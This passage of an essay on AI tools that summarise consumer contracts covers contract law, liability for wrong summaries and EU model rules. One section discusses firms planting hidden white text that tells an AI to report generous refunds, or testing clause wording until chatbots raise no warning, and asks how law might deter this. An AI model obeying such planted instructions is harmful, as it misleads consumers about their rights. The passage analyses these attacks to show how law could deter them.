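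The cost of sorting buyers limits how far firms will go. Two sets of terms mean more legal work and more confusion for staff, and in the example sorting is profitable only if it costs the firm less than $320 per 100 buyers. Publicity is another limit. According to Consumer Reports, Instacart announced that it was ending the pricing practice after an investigation, letters from members of Congress and a reported FTC inquiry. Unequal contracts might be harder to expose, though, because smart readers would receive only the fair version. If a tool published scores based on its users' contracts, the firm would get a good rating, and a non-user who trusted that rating would still get the bad term. To expose the difference, somebody would have to shop without a tool and compare the two contracts.

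Sorting also fails if everyone looks the same to the firm. A browser company could make every visitor look like a smart-reader user. The firm would again have to offer everyone the same contract, and with 20 real users among the 100, it would earn more from the fair one.

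## What the law should do

AI tools that read contracts might seem to remove the need to protect consumers who don't read them. In The Regulatory Review, Arbel and Becher list the remedies that scholars and policymakers have proposed for fine print, including bans on egregious terms, rules that make firms display key terms prominently, rankings, agency oversight, and broad power for judges to strike down terms. A firm facing any of these could reply that its customers had a free app that would have flagged the clause.

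According to Elvy's Jotwell review, Arbel and Becher suggest that consumers' failure to read contracts may be a technological problem that smart readers can help solve, rather than an ethical one that deserves legal intervention. But they acknowledge that other market failures would remain. A tenant with only one broadband provider still couldn't switch, and a borrower who fully understands a $40 late fee may still sign, wrongly expecting never to pay late.

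AI tools that read contracts weaken the case for some remedies more than others. A rule that a term must appear in bold type is less useful once an app can find the term anywhere on the page, but a ban on an egregious term still protects tenants and borrowers. Even the bold-type rule is worth keeping until most customers use the tools, and there is little evidence that they do.

### A duty to write understandable contracts

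Most people in this debate value understanding because it leads to fairer terms. Blasie (2024), in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, imagines a world where every term is fair, and consumers read the terms, understand none of them, and sign anyway. He thinks contract law should treat even this as a problem, because people can't agree to something they had no chance to understand.

Blasie proposes a statute for contracts of adhesion, the forms that a seller writes in advance and won't negotiate. The seller would have to make them understandable to the average intended consumer. A contract for welders could use welding jargon, but a seller targeting people who speak only Spanish would probably need a Spanish version. If the seller didn't meet this standard, there would be no contract, or sometimes only the incomprehensible clause would not be binding. A tenant with an incomprehensible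 lease still couldn't live rent-free, because other doctrines would prevent it.

American legislatures and regulators have passed more than 500 plain-language laws, most of which Blasie considers ineffective. Benoliel and Becher earlier proposed requiring firms to draft online contracts that get a good readability score, according to a separate Jotwell review. Blasie's test is harder for firms to get around, because it depends on whether people understand the contract rather than on sentence length. It would also be more expensive to apply. He deliberately leaves open which characteristics of the average consumer count, and expects experts to dispute them in court.

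Smart readers could turn that open question into a loophole. If judges assume that the average consumer has a phone and a chatbot, a seller could keep an incomprehensible contract and argue that anyone can get it explained in ten seconds. To prevent this, the statute would have to require the contract to pass the test without a chatbot's help. That duty would also help smart readers, since a model has less to leave out when a clause plainly states when customers get refunds.

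### Easy assent in return for stronger review

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, chose a different approach in its Restatement of Consumer Contracts. Restatements summarize the law that courts have made, and judges often follow them, though they don't have to. The ALI Adviser's *Consumer Contracts* lists the Restatement's three drafters, called Reporters, as Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler. Ben-Shahar had argued that not reading contracts is sensible, and Marotta-Wurgler had helped count how few shoppers opened software licences.

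*A Critique of Consumer Advocacy Against the Restatement of the Law* (Berman, 2020) describes the Reporters' proposal as a "grand bargain". Consumers would no longer have to assent meaningfully to fine print, and courts would have stronger powers to deal with bad terms afterwards. *Update on the ALI's Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, by Pridgen, quotes the Reporters' account of what a click on "I Accept" means: "I know I am agreeing to something, but I don't know to what". On this account, the customer trusts the law to deal with anything really bad. Pridgen calls such assent a legal fiction.

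According to the machine-written summary on Arbel's website, Arbel and Becher cited the draft Restatement as an example of consumer protection that assumes people don't read. A customer who gets a good summary before clicking knows what she is agreeing to, which makes it harder to explain why a court should protect her.

The Reporters had tried to build that distinction into the law. McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, explains that they organized early drafts around "salience", meaning whether a term affects the buying decisions of a substantial number of consumers, as prices usually do. The Reporters trusted competition to keep salient terms fair, so they originally proposed that only non-salient boilerplate could be unconscionable, even if the firm had disclosed it properly. Consumer groups and state attorneys general attacked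 the drafts, while business critics feared more litigation. After a floor fight in 2019, the Institute sent the project back for revision. Members approved a compromise in 2022, and the final text came out in 2024.

Under the final Restatement, boilerplate still binds consumers who had reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to review it. Terms may arrive after the purchase if the customer can then cancel. The ALI Adviser's *Adoption of Standard Contract Terms* reproduces a comment defending this as easier for both sides with no loss of protection. But consumers with a smart reader do lose protection, because the tool can't compare contracts before the sale if they arrive afterward.

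In return, consumers gained several protections:

- Courts should prefer the reasonable meaning that goes against the business, and should interpret standard terms to fit consumers' reasonable expectations.
- Any term can be unconscionable, including a salient one.
- Whether notice was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including how consumers ordinarily behave and how this customer dealt with the firm.

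McCoy, who advised on the project, doubts that injured consumers will get meaningful relief. Judges rarely find terms unconscionable, most consumers can't afford to sue, and arbitration clauses keep many out of court. Weise (2025), who acted as an intermediary in the negotiations, instead presents the Restatement as an integrated whole that does not rely on its assent rules alone. McCoy's objection seems stronger in practice, since consumers who can't get to court gain little from a right to have a judge review a term.

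Salience also remains in the comments to the final text, where it could hurt people without smart readers. The comments treat a term's effect on "a large enough number of consumers" as a reason for courts to intervene less. A business can use survey evidence to show such an effect, and smart readers could provide similar evidence. Suppose 6% of a firm's customers use a tool that warns them about its refund clause, and many of them leave. The firm could present those figures as proof that market pressure is keeping the clause in check. If it had also given its tool users a better contract, the other 94% would still be subject to the bad clause and would have a weaker case for challenging it.

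A possible answer is for courts to treat customers without a smart reader as a separate market segment. In a 2015 draft, the Reporters wrote that if a market has distinct segments, a court should ask whether the term is salient within the relevant one.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

When a smart reader makes a mistake, the consumer, the tool's maker or the seller can bear the loss. At present, the consumer usually does. According to the summary on Arbel's website, consumers have limited recourse against the maker or the seller.

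Suppose a customer pays $120 for a year's subscription in a place where the law lets her cancel within 14 days and get her money back. As in the Netflix example, the contract rules out refunds except where the law requires them, but her smart reader shortens this to "refunds are impossible". She changes her mind on day three, but believes the summary and does nothing. She can still get her $120 back until the 14 days are up, but after that she loses it because of the mistake.

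If she sued the tool's maker, it would cite the tool's terms, which probably disclaim accuracy and which she probably didn't read. American courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses in negligence cases. She would also have to prove that she would have asked for the refund if the summary had been right, and no lawyer would take a case over $120.

There is a good argument for making the maker pay anyway. If 10,000 people each lose $120 because of the same mistake, the total is $1.2 million, and the maker could have prevented all of it with one correction that none of the 10,000 could have made. But a free tool may earn very little per user, so its maker might respond to liability by withdrawing it or by ending every answer with advice to consult a lawyer. That advice would make the tool much less useful to people who can't afford a lawyer.

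The seller is not responsible for the summary, and its clause was accurate. Yet it kept $120 that the law would have required it to refund if the customer had asked, and it was far better placed than she was to know the law. One solution is to extend her deadline if the seller never told her plainly about the right. She would not have to prove what was in the summary or why she believed it. EU law already does something similar for most online purchases. If the seller fails to mention the 14-day right of withdrawal, the buyer gets up to 12 more months to use it. Extending the deadline looks like the best rule for the refund case, but it would not help someone whose tool misses a harsh but valid clause.

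The seller's position is worse if it supplied the tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a reduced bereavement fare.

All these remedies depend on the customer realizing that something went wrong. Furth-Matzkin (2025) reports that when a seller lies and the signed contract contradicts the lie, people without legal training wrongly expect courts to enforce the contract as written. The fine print also makes them less willing to take legal action. A confident summary of the same fine print could easily discourage them further.

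### Leaving the duty to read where it is

Arbel and Becher want policymakers to resist prematurely enlarging the duty to read. Courts still give some weight to Williston's idea that people who can't read a contract should ask for help. Blasie cites a 2008 Pennsylvania case about a man who signed an English release he couldn't read. The court observed that he could have asked someone who read both English and Spanish to translate it, or asked whether the junkyard had a Spanish-speaking employee.

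Applying the same reasoning to smart readers would reward firms for misleading these tools. The customer would get a false summary and could then no longer argue that she hadn't understood the contract, because a smart reader had been available.

It is hard to decide when expanding the duty to read would no longer be premature. Even if good tools exist, courts would need to know how often the tools get unusual clauses wrong, and whether people with poor English or little money use them.

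A separate problem is that a customer who uses a smart reader could lose a defence that she would have kept by reading nothing. Under a comment in a 2016 draft of the Restatement, proof that a consumer actually knew the terms was enough to satisfy the notice requirement, and a saved chat could provide that proof. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell her not to use the tool. Courts could reduce the problem by holding users only to what the tool correctly told them.

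### Why tricking a model is hard to treat as hacking

In The Regulatory Review, Arbel and Becher called the legal system "ill-equipped to detect or deter" adversarial attacks. Anti-hacking law is a poor remedy because the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who enter a computer, or a part of one, without permission. A firm that plants a misleading sentence in its own contract publishes a document that the customer then gives to the tool, so the firm doesn't enter anybody's computer.

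The Act also forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorization by sending it information or code, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that a hidden instruction does this by corrupting the tool's answer, but the instruction leaves the model itself unchanged. Models also produce bad answers from innocent text, and if a bad answer counted as damage, it would be hard to explain why ordinary slanted writing did not cause damage too. A customer who sued under the Act would also usually need at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

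Laws against deception fit better because they cover misleading people and don't require a break-in. A firm would struggle to honestly explain white text that instructs an AI to report generous refunds. Visible wording that happens to make a model describe a contract favorably is much harder to prosecute. The Restatement's rule that unclear terms are read against the business may not help either, since an attack can leave the legal meaning clear.

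Proof might come from the firm's own files. Blasie describes how AT&T tested an envelope, a cover letter and a contract to make sure customers would not read a new arbitration clause. The records came out in litigation. Emails showing that a firm tried a dozen versions of a liability clause on popular chatbots and kept the one that raised no warning would likewise be strong evidence of its purpose. A firm that had simply copied the clause from a template would have no such emails.

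### Unequal terms as an unfair practice

Arbel and Becher suggest using unfair and deceptive practices law against firms that give worse terms to people without smart readers. Ordinary discrimination law covers characteristics such as race and sex, not whether someone has a smart reader.

Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In the earlier example, the firm takes an extra $4 from each of 80 buyers who have no smart reader. Each loss is small, but regulators can add up small losses across many people. The firm's best defence would be that the buyers could have avoided the loss by installing a free smart reader. A court that accepted this defence would in effect be extending the duty to read to include using such a tool.

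The 80 didn't know a better contract existed, so they had no reason to look for it. The secrecy also supports a claim of deception, especially if the firm advertises a good rating based on the contract that only tool users get. But these arguments would be hard to use against a firm that openly offered two contracts and charged less for the harsher one, since some buyers might sensibly choose the cheaper deal.

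### Judges and agencies with their own smart readers

According to the summary on Arbel's website, Arbel and Becher also want to use smart readers to improve how judges interpret contracts and how agencies oversee them. For instance, an agency could run every gym contract in a state through a model and have its staff check the ones that seem to forbid cancellation. It could also shop with and without a smart reader to see whether a firm offers different contracts to people who use one.

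Having an agency use a model to read contracts may be the most practical of Arbel and Becher's ideas, because it works even if consumers never install anything. It also avoids the problem McCoy raises of consumers who can't get to court. But a firm that knew which model the agency used could write its contracts to get past that model. The agency would therefore have to keep its methods private, change models from time to time, and have staff read a random sample of contracts.

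Judges have to be more careful with these tools. A model might help a judge see how a layperson would understand a clause, which matters if the law protects reasonable expectations. But in Arbel and Hoffman's later experiment, models did much worse on clauses that departed from the usual rule. A judge could mistake a good description of normal industry practice for the meaning of the contract.

### European rules for digital assistants

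The closest match to these proposals is a set of 25 model articles from the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organization. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announces the articles, which the institute's fellows adopted on April 15, 2025. They are a non-binding template for legislators and cover the design and supply of AI assistants for consumer transactions, the contracts people make with the assistants' help, and suppliers' liability to third parties.

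Unlike a smart reader, these assistants can help conclude a contract as well as explain it. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* distinguishes the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from any contract the assistant helps the consumer make with a business. In the refund case, the customer's complaint about the summary falls under her contract with the supplier. The rules on supply therefore address the same problem as Arbel and Becher's proposal on liability for errors. The rules on third parties would not help her, because she is the supplier's own customer.

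The European Law Institute's earlier work is closer to Arbel and Becher's other concerns. Its 2023 interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, includes principles against obstructing, discriminating against or manipulating digital assistants. These correspond to the proposals on unequal terms and adversarial attacks. Draft wording in the University of Reading's *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023) would also give consumers a right to use digital assistants and stop traders from blocking them.

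Slides by Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), who helped draft the model rules, list a more general principle that the operator of an automated system should bear its risks. This would protect the customer only if "operator" means the company behind the tool and not the person using it. The slides also mention the EU's revised directive on defective products, which covers software but not purely financial losses, so she could not use it to recover her $120.

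The European Law Institute is now working with the United Nations body for trade law on model contract terms for businesses and consumers that use digital assistants. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives the project's end date as March 2027.

The EU is also planning a Digital Fairness Act. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the think tank CERRE's advice on the Act, recommends filling gaps in consumer law and simplifying existing rules. Its subjects include digital contracts, subscriptions and personalization. Rules on personalization could reach firms that vary their terms according to whether a customer uses a smart reader, a practice Arbel and Becher wanted the law on unfair and deceptive practices to stop.

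Arbel and Becher's warning about the duty to read is less urgent in Europe. Under a 1993 EU directive, an unfair term that the parties did not negotiate individually does not bind the consumer, whether or not the consumer read it.
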